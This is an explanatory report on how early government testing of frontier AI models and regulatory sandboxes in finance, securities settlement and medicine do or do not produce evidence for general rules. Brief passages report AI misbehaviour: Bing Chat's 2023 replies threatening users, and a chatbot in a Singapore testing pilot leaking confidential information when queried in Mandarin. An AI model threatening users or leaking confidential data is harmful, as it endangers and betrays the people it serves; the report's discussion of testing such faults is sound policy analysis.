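# Early government access and sandbox testing as evidence for rules on frontier AI

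## What counts as early access, a sandbox, and evidence for a rule?

Public authorities often examine new products before their release. Medicines regulators review trials before a drug goes on sale, aviation authorities study an aircraft design before airlines fly it, and since the mid-2010s financial regulators have let firms test new services on a few customers under supervision. Similarly, companies that build the most capable AI models now let some governments test a model before its release. The testers learn about that model, but they may not learn anything that could justify a law for all such models. Regulators in finance, medicine and aviation have faced the same problem for much longer.

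### Who tests, who bears the risk, who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive. Lawmakers therefore tend to use a measurable proxy, such as the computing power or money that went into a model. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, acknowledge that both can be poor proxies for danger, but argue that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

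Early government access means that a government body can examine a frontier AI model before its general release, either because the developer agrees or because a law requires it. In the United States, this access is voluntary. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for access of up to 30 days before a developer releases certain models to other trusted partners.

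The term "regulatory sandbox" is harder to define. No definition is universally accepted, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which draws on a 2025 discussion among experts from seven countries. Usually, a regulator temporarily relaxes or waives some rules while a firm tests a new product under the regulator's supervision. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, covers "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which providers develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time and according to a plan. It includes supervision but not a waiver of rules. This difference affects what evidence a sandbox can provide. A regulator that suspends a rule can observe what happens without it, while one that keeps the rule in force mostly learns how hard firms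 find it to comply.

Sandboxes still share some features. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes cohorts, often of four to twenty organisations, with test periods of three months to two years. It dates the first sandbox to British finance in 2015, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that transport, energy, telecommunications and health have since acquired their own. The regulator builds the sandbox, and firms propose what to test in it. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Regulators’ Experimentation Toolkit*, a handbook for Canadian officials, treats the firms' role as the key to the definition.

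The authority usually initiates a pilot programme, trying on a small scale something it may later extend, such as a public service, a licensing procedure, or a draft rule that at first applies to a handful of firms. Product approval is a regulator's decision that a particular product may be sold or used.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who bears the risk during the test | Who decides, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
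| Early government access | Government staff, or specialists working with them | Nobody outside the test, if containment holds | The developer decides on release, unless a law gives the government a say |
| Regulatory sandbox | The firm, under supervision | A limited group of real users, or nobody if the test stays in a laboratory | The regulator decides on entry and terms; ordinary law governs what follows |
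| Pilot programme | The authority, or firms that follow its design | The people and firms in the pilot | The authority decides whether to extend the scheme |
| Product approval | Usually the firm; the regulator reviews the results | Trial participants | The regulator decides whether this product may go on sale |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice. A regulator can run a pilot inside a sandbox, and early access would become product approval if a government could block the release of a model that did badly in testing.

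### What a test can justify

In an invented case, a company makes a gas heater that shuts itself off when carbon monoxide builds up. Inspectors run it 500 times in a sealed room, and each time it stops within a minute. They might conclude that shops may sell this heater. They might also conclude that the law should require every gas heater to stop within a minute.

The 500 runs support the sale fairly directly. We have to assume that a sealed room is enough like a kitchen and that the company will keep building the heater it submitted, but inspectors can check both. The legal requirement depends on claims about other heaters, makers and remedies that no number of further runs could establish: that heaters without a shut-off poison people often enough to matter, that the right limit is a minute rather than ten seconds or five minutes, that other makers can meet it at a bearable price, and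 that no simpler remedy, such as a vent, would work as well. Evidence that bears on the sale of this one heater is product evidence, and evidence that bears on a requirement for all heaters is rule evidence.

A bad result would not have been enough evidence for a rule either. Suppose the heater had kept burning in ten of the 500 runs. The inspectors could refuse it, and they would have a reason to look at other heaters with the same sensor, but they would not yet know whether the sensor was at fault or only this company's wiring.

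Singapore ran a pilot in which 17 organisations that deploy AI applications worked with 16 specialist testers. The OECD reports that one chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. For the firm, that is a fault to repair. The OECD takes it to demonstrate the importance of multilingual testing, which is a claim about chatbots in general. The claim is plausible, but one chatbot doesn't show how common the fault is, and an official considering whether to make every firm pay for tests in several languages would want to know that.

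A trial can also produce evidence for a rule without reaching a verdict on any product. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation gives the example of a regulator that has to choose between two disclosure requirements for a new class of product and compares how they perform. This tests the requirements themselves. A trial is more likely to help officials write a rule if they vary something the rule could change, or at least compare several products, because a careful examination of one product mostly yields knowledge of that product.

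### Five steps from a test to a rule

Five things must happen for a test to shape a rule in a way that others can check. Someone must get access to the product, test it, and reach a finding. The finding must then enter the record that an authority will rely on, and the authority must make the rule. Many rules instead follow an accident or a political bargain, but when supervised testing is supposed to supply the reasons for a rule, it can't do so if any of these steps fails.

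According to the Centre for Regulatory Innovation, Singapore used sandbox testing to develop rules for telemedicine. Doctors and firms had begun offering remote services that the law either did not cover or prohibited. The Ministry of Health opened a sandbox that lifted the prohibitions, had physicians trained to use telemedicine safely, and compared the new services with traditional care. It then used the comparison to develop a regulatory framework. Because one ministry both oversaw the trial and developed the framework, it avoided several of the difficulties described below.

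If testers have no right to access and depend on a developer's consent, the developer can refuse, hand the model over too late for serious work, or supply a version that differs from the one it will release. Testers who need to be invited back may also have some reason to be lenient.

Even with access, a test may be poor. Under the Canadian handbook, an experiment should have a defined hypothesis or learning objective, clarity about how to read each possible outcome, and time limits or checkpoints from the start. An exercise that merely gathers support for a decision already made does not count as an experiment. AI tests are also prone to a subtler fault, which is measuring something other than what their labels suggest. Casper and colleagues cite work by Ren and others, who found that many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the harmlessness of AI systems mainly tracked general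 capability. A rule based on such scores would reward models for their capability rather than their harmlessness.

A sound finding can then go unpublished. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant whose replies were sometimes aggressive and threatened users. The company patched it but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. Sandboxes carry a similar risk, since the supervising body may publish its closing report or, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, share it only within government. Secrecy can be justified, because a precise account of how a model assists a crime such as burglary also helps people commit it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the finding or repeating the test.

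The record, the least familiar of the five steps, is the body of data, comments and reasoning on which a public authority bases a rule. In many legal systems a court can strike down a rule if the authority cannot show its reasons, so a confidential result that officials cannot cite may be of little use to them. A record also lets others see whether the test influenced the rule. In 2024 Utah set up an AI laboratory programme that can exempt firms from some state rules while they run pilots. It worked on mental health first, and the state then passed a law on mental-health chatbots. In one passage of its account, the Forum credits the laboratory with the law, and in another it says only that the law came afterwards. Both may be accurate, but readers would need a record linking particular findings to particular clauses to tell whether the laboratory's work led to the law.

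Last, the body that has the evidence may lack the legal power to act on it. A testing institute can advise a legislature, but the legislature may have other priorities. Even a regulator may make recommendations instead of binding rules. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with the employment service France Travail on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. It afterwards recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts that tell users to enter as little personal data as possible. These recommendations do not have the force of a new rule, though firms may well follow them. The OECD finds that translating sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has considerable experience with regulatory experiments.

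### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Governments use early access and sandboxes for AI because their ordinary sources of information are inadequate. Regulators usually read existing research and consult the industry. But the Centre for Regulatory Innovation points out that with a new technology, the information they need, including how people will use and abuse the product, may be fragmentary, contested or missing. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world*, a study of schemes in six countries from Brazil to Thailand, accordingly treats sandboxes as valuable mainly for what policymakers learn from them, especially where no AI law exists yet.

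A legislature that writes rules without such evidence may target the wrong risk. For example, it might regulate rude chatbots in detail while automated hacking causes the serious damage. But if it waits for the evidence, it may act only after the harm has happened and firms have built their businesses around the practice in question. People who accept both points still disagree about which matters more.

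One camp wants a high standard of proof before governments commit themselves. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should address only risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. A central idea is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting AI models imposes a burden and leaves the danger roughly unchanged. This argument is serious, and it need not mean inaction. Many who make it also want developers to evaluate models before release, and outside testers to disclose how much time and access they had and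 who paid them.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, so a policy that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more proof to delay regulation long after there was reason to act.

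Casper and colleagues base their positive case on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since governments would learn more from model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. They list fifteen such measures and checked seven jurisdictions against them in February 2025. The United Kingdom had one of the fifteen, a government institute that evaluates AI, and none of the duties on developers.

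Casper and colleagues are confident that process rules impose little burden, which seems better founded for some rules than for others. A registration form is a small burden, but an outside risk assessment may delay a release. Someone must also first decide which risks the assessors should look for, and that is hard to do in the risk-neutral way Casper and colleagues intend. They answer the complaint about burdens partly by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding of these practices.

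The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard of evidence to highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues mostly defend policy that commits a government to rather little. They still disagree about who should have to produce the missing evidence and what developers may do in the meantime. A legal duty to admit government testers before release would count as process regulation under this scheme, and would need no prior proof that the model is dangerous. If the same law let the government block a release because of the test results, it would be substantive regulation, and even Casper and colleagues allow that thin evidence can be a reason to delay regulation of that kind.

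## What have financial sandboxes taught rule-makers?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, proposed the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and began taking applications in June 2016. Its feasibility report, *Regulatory sandbox*, promised businesses a "safe space" for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The aims were mostly commercial: to bring new ideas to market sooner and more cheaply, make it easier for innovators to find investors, get more products tested, and help firms build in consumer safeguards. The FCA did not list better rules among these aims, which explains much about the evidence the sandbox later produced.

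### One test, from application to final report

One early participant wanted to send money from Britain to South Africa using a digital currency, bypassing the usual payment channels. It would change a customer's pounds into the digital currency, transfer that, and then change it into rand. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes both this test and the general procedure.

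An applicant had to carry out or support financial services business in the UK, offer something genuinely innovative, identify a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox to run its test, and be ready to start. Each successful applicant got a case officer, who helped design the test and brought in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA.

Most participants also needed a licence, since British firms may not carry on regulated financial activities without authorisation. The FCA therefore most often used restricted authorisation, under which a firm met requirements in proportion to its test and could not exceed the volumes in its testing plan. The FCA could also give a firm individual guidance on how the rules applied to its case, waive or change a rule for that firm, or issue a "no enforcement action letter", promising not to take action over the test if the firm kept to the agreed terms. A newcomer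 still had to show that it was competent and financially viable.

The FCA ran two six-month test periods a year. Every firm needed an exit plan so that it could stop at any point with as little harm as possible to participating customers. One firm used its plan when too few customers signed up. The FCA also added safeguards to suit the product. It often made firms that sent money through digital currencies guarantee the full amount and refund the customer if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the market value interest-free. The FCA made it hold extra capital in case the sales fell through.

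All the transfers to South Africa arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes. The firm compared its price with those of a range of established competitors and found that its own was between 5% and 50% lower than the best alternative. Like every participant, it had to submit a final report before leaving the sandbox.

That is encouraging for this firm's customers, although the firm made the comparison itself. The FCA also noticed that swings in the value of digital currencies, uncertain execution times, transaction fees and a shortage of exchanges had limited the success of several tests of this kind. An observation about several firms comes closer to a basis for a rule, such as one on what a money-transfer company must tell customers about delays. But the FCA gave no figures for how often these problems occurred, which an official drafting such a rule would need.

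### The results of the first year

The first two cohorts attracted 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those firms had tested or were testing by October 2017. The other nine dropped out for reasons such as failing to secure a partner. Three quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished received investment during or after the test, and about a third of those that tested changed their business model significantly because of what they had learned.

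The FCA called these figures indicators of success, and they are by the sandbox's own aims, but they are weak evidence about almost anything else. The FCA had rejected about two thirds of applicants using criteria that favour well-prepared firms, so the accepted firms' results are a poor guide to how an ordinary newcomer would do. A launch rate also counts products that customers later regret the same as products that serve them well.

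Some safeguards prevented the FCA from observing the harm that a rule-maker would most want to measure. Several firms tested automated financial advice, and in most cases the FCA had a qualified adviser check the output. In one test, the customer received a report immediately, with an instruction not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Leaving out such a check would be hard to defend, at least in a first trial. But if the check works, no customer acts on bad advice, and the FCA cannot observe what bad advice would have cost them. The FCA could still count how often the adviser overruled the algorithm, which would help in deciding whether to require human review of all such services, but its report doesn't include that figure.

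One test did have a comparison group. A large firm's customers let it share their current-account data with a technology company, which worked out when they could afford to move money into savings. These customers saved at a significantly higher rate than comparable customers outside the test. This is good evidence that the product works, and better than most start-ups could offer, but it does not settle how regulators should treat data-sharing in general, because that also depends on what less careful firms would do with the data.

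The best evidence about rules came from firms that ran into barriers. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance during a test needed authorisation as insurers, and many could not meet the initial requirements. Firms that wanted to run a multilateral trading facility, a type of trading venue, needed substantial capital and systems that had passed demanding stress tests. Insurance start-ups could instead act as intermediaries and leave the risk with an established insurer. Several firms also found that banks would not give them accounts, and the FCA was concerned about what looked like blanket refusals of certain kinds of applicant. When firms with different products run into the same barrier, their difficulties are more likely to come from the barrier than from any one product.

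The FCA cautioned that the insurance and trading cases represented a very small part of the market. They are also only part of an argument for changing the rules. The tests showed that the entry requirements keep small insurers out, but not whether the requirements should be relaxed. Those requirements exist partly to ensure that an insurer can pay its claims, and nobody ran a trial without them.

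The FCA said it would use what it learned in policymaking and supervision, but its report does not name a rule that it had changed because of a test. This is unsurprising after one year, and the FCA thought it too early for robust conclusions even about competition, the sandbox's main purpose. Still, outsiders cannot use the report to trace a finding from a test to a rule.

### What investors' money can and cannot measure

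*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) supplied a comparison that the FCA's own figures lacked. Firms that enter a sandbox may already be better than other start-ups, so simply comparing the two groups would credit the sandbox with the firms' own quality. But firms entered the British sandbox in cohorts, so some were still outside it when others joined. Researchers can therefore compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it enters with the change over the same period at firms outside the sandbox.

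Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms in the sandbox go from raising £1 million a year to £1.3 million, while comparable firms outside go from £1 million to £1.15 million. Investors were evidently putting more money into both groups, so the method subtracts the outside firms' £150,000 gain from the sandbox firms' £300,000 gain and attributes the remaining £150,000 to the sandbox.

Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital increased by 50%, so a firm with a 10% chance would then have a 15% chance. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

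The timing of entry leaves some room for doubt. The FCA admitted firms that were ready to test, and a start-up that is ready to test is probably also ready to approach investors. Staggered entry removes the effects of a general boom, but does not by itself remove the effect of firms entering when they are ready to raise money.

Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase, the result is weak evidence about consumer harm. Investors care about expected profit, and a supervised test makes profit more predictable by reducing the risk that a regulator will later object to the business. Participants told the FCA that its oversight reassured investors. A lender whose terms were lawful but ruinous for borrowers could benefit from that reassurance too. To measure harm, researchers would need data on complaints, losses and defaults, preferably from several years after launch.

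The study does not measure the quality of rules, and it was not meant to. It compares firms inside and outside a sandbox, all of which operate under the same national rulebook. Investment could increase under rules that are too strict, too lax or about right. A finance ministry deciding whether to open a sandbox should take the result seriously, but officials deciding what to require of firms need other evidence, and the legal scholar Hilary Allen doubts that sandboxes can provide much of it.

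### The Digital Securities Sandbox

A later British scheme tests the law itself. When someone sells a share or a bond, the ownership record has to change and the seller has to receive the money. This process is called settlement, and an institution called a central securities depository runs it. Some firms would like to settle trades on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties hold in synchronised copies. The existing law was written for older technology. For example, it requires certain securities to be in "book-entry form", and a settlement system on a distributed ledger may not comply.

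The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* sets out a route from test to law in three consecutive sections. Section 13 lets the Treasury create a sandbox for a limited period and disapply or modify legislation for the participants, but not amend or repeal it. One stated purpose of the test is to assess "whether or how relevant enactments should apply" to the new way of working. Section 14 requires the Treasury to report to Parliament on how efficient or effective the arrangements were, and whether and how it proposes to make them permanent.

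Section 15 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* then allows the Treasury to make the tested arrangements permanent by regulations. Both Houses must approve any regulations that amend an Act of Parliament, while other regulations stand unless one House objects. Parliament granted this power before the test began, so a successful test need not be followed by years of waiting for parliamentary time, as an ordinary pilot can be.

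The route requires less evidence than it may appear to. Section 15 sets no minimum number of participants or transactions, and the Treasury can adopt the tested arrangements "with such variations" as it considers appropriate, so the permanent law may differ from anything firms have tried. The public record may also be limited, because the Act requires the Treasury to consult the regulators on its report but not to publish what they say. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13*, a transcript of the 2022 committee debate, records a proposed amendment that would have required the Treasury to publish the FCA's detailed views.

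The Treasury first used the power in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (Digital Securities Sandbox) Regulations 2023*, which took effect in January 2024. The regulations exempt participants from much of the UK's regulation on central securities depositories and widen some of its definitions, so that a "securities account" can include a digital wallet. The Bank of England, which oversees settlement, and the FCA, which oversees trading venues, can write temporary rules for participants on the same subjects. These are easier to revise than a statute when a test reveals a problem.

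The Bank of England's *Guidance on the operation of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2024) sets out four gates that a firm passes through. The limits below are for gilts (British government bonds) and come from the March 2025 version. A June 2026 update clarified the regulators' approach to limits.

| Gate | What the firm may do after passing | Limit on gilts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test and prepare, without live business | Zero |
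| 2 | Issue and settle real securities | £600 million per firm, or up to £1.25 billion on request |
| 3 | Grow, under stricter standards | Higher for each firm, within the limit for the whole sandbox of £8 billion to £13.1 billion |
| 4 | Operate outside the sandbox, under a possible permanent regime | None |

Because of these limits, the Bank can require less at Gate 2 than it does of a full depository. Firms attest to their own compliance, and supervisors focus on a few risks, including breaches of the limits and large losses of assets. The Bank acknowledges that limits on volume may not contain a cyber attack, since even a small depository could spread one to connected institutions.

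The limits also restrict what the Bank can learn. A depository that holds £600 million of gilts can show that its ledger settles trades correctly, but not what would happen in a panic if half the market depended on it. Gate 3 partly addresses this problem by letting firms grow in stages. The Bank planned to publish draft rules for that gate, and a revised draft of the permanent standards, once the sandbox had been running for a little over a year.

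Progress has been slower than that timetable implies. The sandbox opened in September 2024. In July 2026 CryptoUK (2026), a trade body for digital-asset companies, complained that 16 firms had passed Gate 1 but none had completed a live transaction after about 18 months. That month HSBC's platform, Orion, became the first to win approval to go live (The TRADE, *HSBC approved for Bank of England's digital sandbox*, 2026). ClearToken followed in September and describes itself as the second (The Paypers, *ClearToken CSD gets Bank of England approval*). The government plans to issue a short-dated digital gilt inside the sandbox by the end of March 2027. By November 2026 the Bank had approved a link between the depositories of HSBC and the London Stock Exchange Group that will give investors access to the gilt, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK Moves Closer To Launching First Digitally Native Government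 Bond* (2026).

The Treasury must report to Parliament by 10 January 2028. If the digital gilt is issued on time, the Treasury will have about a year's experience of it by then. One short-dated government bond will show little about how company shares and corporate bonds would fare, so the quality of the evidence will depend on how many private issues follow. The regulators expect to stop taking applications around March 2027, according to the FCA's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)*, and the scheme ends around the end of 2028 unless the government extends it.

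The Bank of England has already changed a rule inside the sandbox. In its 2025 guidance, the Bank refused to let firms settle trades in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency, because it considered them riskier than money in a commercial bank. On 30 June 2026 it announced that firms could apply to use particular stablecoins that meet its minimum requirements. The Bank's *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard* explains that observing their use will help it decide how to treat stablecoins in wholesale markets after the sandbox closes, including whether regulations need amending. Varying a rule to learn about it is a sensible use of a sandbox. But the Bank made this change before any platform had permission to go live, so the reasons for it cannot have come from live trading in the sandbox.

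Commercial pressure may also decide the permanent rules before much evidence exists. In 2026 the Bank and the FCA consulted on tokenisation, which means representing assets as digital tokens on a ledger, and received 123 responses, according to the National Law Review's *UK Regulators Publish Tokenisation Feedback Statement and Call for Input*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Tokenisation* (2026) reports that respondents asked the regulators to move from pilots and sandboxes to permanent arrangements. The regulators changed no rules in response and promised a roadmap by the end of the year. They had already said they would consider with the Treasury whether to extend or modify the sandbox or to change the depositories regulation itself, according to Linklaters' *UK regulators seek input on tokenisation of wholesale financial markets*.

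CryptoUK wants a defined path from sandbox evidence to the standards for permanent authorisation, which is a fair request because firms have paid to take part. A firm's clean record in the sandbox is a reason to authorise that firm. But the Treasury and the Bank will also have to decide whether the law should let every depository keep its records on a ledger. That decision is harder and would require comparing several ledgers with conventional settlement, including how each performs when something fails.

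### The European Union's pilot

The European Union started earlier and wrote its limits into legislation. Regulation 2022/858, its pilot regime for trading and settling securities on distributed ledgers, has applied since March 2023. It also exempts participants from parts of the ordinary law. It admits only shares in companies worth less than €500 million and, in general, bond issues of less than €1 billion. An operator may not admit a new security if that would take the total value of securities on its system above €6 billion.

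Only three operators had obtained authorisation by June 2025, when the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the regime. It recommended making the limits more flexible and the regime permanent. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed raising the ceilings and admitting more kinds of security.

With only three participants, the pilot gives legislators little evidence about distributed ledgers and more about its own terms. Low limits are a plausible reason for the low turnout, because a firm has to build an expensive system for a small amount of business. The British experience suggests that they are not the whole explanation. The Bank of England can revise its limits by updating its guidance, while the EU has to amend a regulation, yet the British sandbox also went nearly two years without a live platform.

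### AI Live Testing

The FCA has since extended supervised testing to AI. In 2025 it opened AI Live Testing to financial firms that were close to using an AI system with customers, and in December it named the first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme covers only financial services, so it is narrower than the sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

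As with earlier trials of automated advice, each firm tests a particular use of AI on its own customers. A bank can measure how often its assistant gives unsuitable guidance, and the FCA can compare the results across banks. If the same fault kept appearing despite different safeguards, the FCA would have some evidence for a rule on how banks supervise such tools. It would learn much less about the general-purpose model behind the assistant, which the bank may have bought from a developer that is not part of the test.

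## How has testing before sale shaped the rules for medicines and medical software?

Unlike firms that choose to enter a financial sandbox, drug companies in the United States must test a new medicine on people and show the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA also regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device. It uses most of these results only to decide whether a single product can go on sale. But it asks many companies similar questions, and in at least one case their combined answers led it to change what it asks of all of them.

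### From the first human trial to approval

Two disasters led to the laws that require this testing. In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without checking whether it was safe. It killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had not approved it, but its American distributor had given samples to more than a thousand doctors for a supposed trial. In 1962 Congress tightened control over trials and required proof that a drug works.

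The thalidomide scandal was about birth defects, not about whether the drug worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the scandal gave his bill the support it had lacked. The disaster therefore explains why Congress acted in 1962, but not everything Congress required.

A company now begins by filing an investigational new drug application. According to FDA's *Step 3*, this must contain results from animal studies, manufacturing information, the plan for the proposed trial and data from any earlier human research. The FDA then has 30 days to object. It can impose a clinical hold, which stops all or part of the study until the company answers its concerns. If the FDA doesn't object, it typically sends no approval letter, and the company may start after the 30 days, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND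 Application Process*.

The trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 healthy people to learn what it does in the body, according to Mondaq's *Tips to Follow and Mistakes to Avoid*. In phase 2, they try it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers give the drug to more people only after a smaller test has gone well, as with the Bank of England's gates for digital securities.

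The company then applies for permission to sell the drug, submitting all its animal and human data. It needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the 1962 law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. A controlled trial includes a comparison group, so a company can't just report that most of its patients recovered. The FDA long took "investigations" to mean at least two trials, but since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

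The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. A company that has shown that its drug lowers blood pressure in adults may not advertise it for migraine, though doctors may prescribe it for that. The company also has to keep reporting side effects, because trials miss rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of including even one such injury. The FDA can require further trials after approval, change the warnings on the label or withdraw the drug.

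All this is product evidence. A successful phase 3 trial justifies selling one drug for one purpose, but it provides very little evidence about what the FDA should require of the next company.

### What two limits on heart risk meant

Diabetes drugs are an exception. The FDA used to approve them mainly because they lowered blood sugar, reasonably assuming that this would protect patients from complications. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, and found more heart attacks among patients who took it. Heart disease is a leading cause of death in people with diabetes, so a treatment that increased it could do more harm than good.

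In December 2008 the FDA asked makers of all new type 2 diabetes drugs to rule out a serious increase in heart risk. The guidance was not binding, but a company that ignored it could expect trouble getting its drug approved. The FDA set limits of 1.8 and 1.3 on the upper end of a confidence interval.

For example, suppose 5,000 patients take a new drug, 5,000 take a placebo, and 25 people in each group have a heart attack or stroke or die of heart disease. The risk ratio, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, is exactly 1, but with so few events, chance could be hiding a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.58 to 1.74. Its upper end is below 1.8, so the drug meets the first limit but not the second. If the trial continues until 120 people in each group have had such an event,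 the interval narrows to about 0.78 to 1.28, and the drug meets both limits.

The limit of 1.8 therefore required a company to collect enough data to make an 80% increase in heart attacks implausible. It did not mean that the FDA would tolerate an increase of that size. A drug could fail because it was dangerous or because its maker had studied too few people.

A company whose interval ended below 1.8 could sell its drug, but if the interval still extended above 1.3, it had to complete a larger trial afterwards. Because chance can make a harmless drug look risky, a company needs about 120 events to have a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit with such a drug, and about 610 to have the same chance of meeting 1.3. If two patients in 100 have an event each year, 610 events means following some 15,000 people for two years. Requiring that many events before approval would have delayed useful drugs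 for years. Allowing companies to complete the larger trial after approval let patients have the drugs sooner, but left those patients with some of the remaining risk.

The large outcome trials did not reveal the increase in heart attacks and strokes that the FDA had feared. A trial of saxagliptin in about 16,500 patients, published in 2013, found a ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. A 2015 trial of empagliflozin found a ratio of 0.86 with an upper limit of 0.99, which suggests that the drug prevents some of these events. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a draft replacement. In the draft, the FDA no longer asks every company to rule out a particular increase in heart risk. It asks instead for broader safety data, including data on older patients and on people with heart or kidney disease.

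These trials could support changing a general requirement because companies had tested many drugs against the same kind of outcome, with comparison groups and thousands of patients. Much of that evidence existed because of the 2008 guidance. The financial sandboxes produced no comparable evidence because each firm largely chose its own test and measure of success.

Even so, the FDA's outside advisers were closely divided in 2018, voting 10 to 9 to keep the demand in some form. One argument for keeping it is that good results for existing kinds of drug don't guarantee good results for a new kind. Another is that large trials reveal effects nobody was looking for. In the saxagliptin trial, patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure about 27% more often, although their overall ratio was 1.00. Without the 2008 demand, the company might never have run a trial large enough to detect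 this.

### Assessing the firm instead of the product

Drugs change little after approval, whereas software companies may want to update a product every few weeks. The FDA therefore considered whether it could rely less on reviewing each product and more on assessing its maker. A company with good engineering, a record of fixing faults and a commitment to monitoring its products would get a shorter review, or perhaps none for low-risk software.

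The FDA launched a pilot of this idea in July 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. It stayed below ten because American law requires it to get approval from the White House's budget office to collect identical information from ten or more participants, according to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

Staff visited companies or met them remotely for what the FDA called excellence appraisals, asking how they designed, tested and updated their software. They also gathered about 250 performance measures, from complaints and defects to how often a company had to reverse an update. The FDA then tried two kinds of test:

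- Reviewers looked again at software that the FDA had already assessed, using a summary of an appraisal in place of some of the usual documents. A short statement that the company had passed was workable, and so was a detailed report. A summary between the two raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.
- For new products, the FDA planned to compare its normal review with a mock file based on the appraisal and a shorter review. The normal review still decided whether the product went on sale, so the test put no patient at additional risk.

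The comparison of new products was the better test of the idea, but few products were available for it, partly for legal reasons. According to Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, three senators complained in 2018 that the FDA was exceeding its powers, and the agency responded by tying the pilot to De Novo, an existing route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

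The FDA could not test enough products, and the De Novo route also kept it from limiting the pilot's effects to participants. When the FDA lets a device through this route, it sets requirements, known as special controls, for that type of device. These also apply to later devices that are substantially equivalent, whoever makes them. If the FDA had written special controls to suit a pilot participant, companies that had never joined the pilot would have had to meet them too. The British Treasury avoided this problem in its Digital Securities Sandbox because Parliament had let it change the law for participants alone.

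It also made an understandable mistake by starting the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early. The results were too vague to support decisions on products, and companies were hard to compare. The Canadian handbook on regulatory experiments calls for a defined question at the start to prevent this problem.

The pilot answered part of the main question. The FDA concluded that an appraisal of the company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. A company can have excellent engineers and still build an app that misreads heart rhythms in some patients. The appraisal might shorten a review by covering what all of a company's products have in common.

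It is much less clear whether good appraisals predict safe products. The FDA observed that the participants relied on processes associated with high-quality software, but it had picked these nine volunteers partly for their quality. To learn whether it could use appraisals to distinguish good companies from bad ones, the FDA would have had to appraise some bad ones and follow their products for years.

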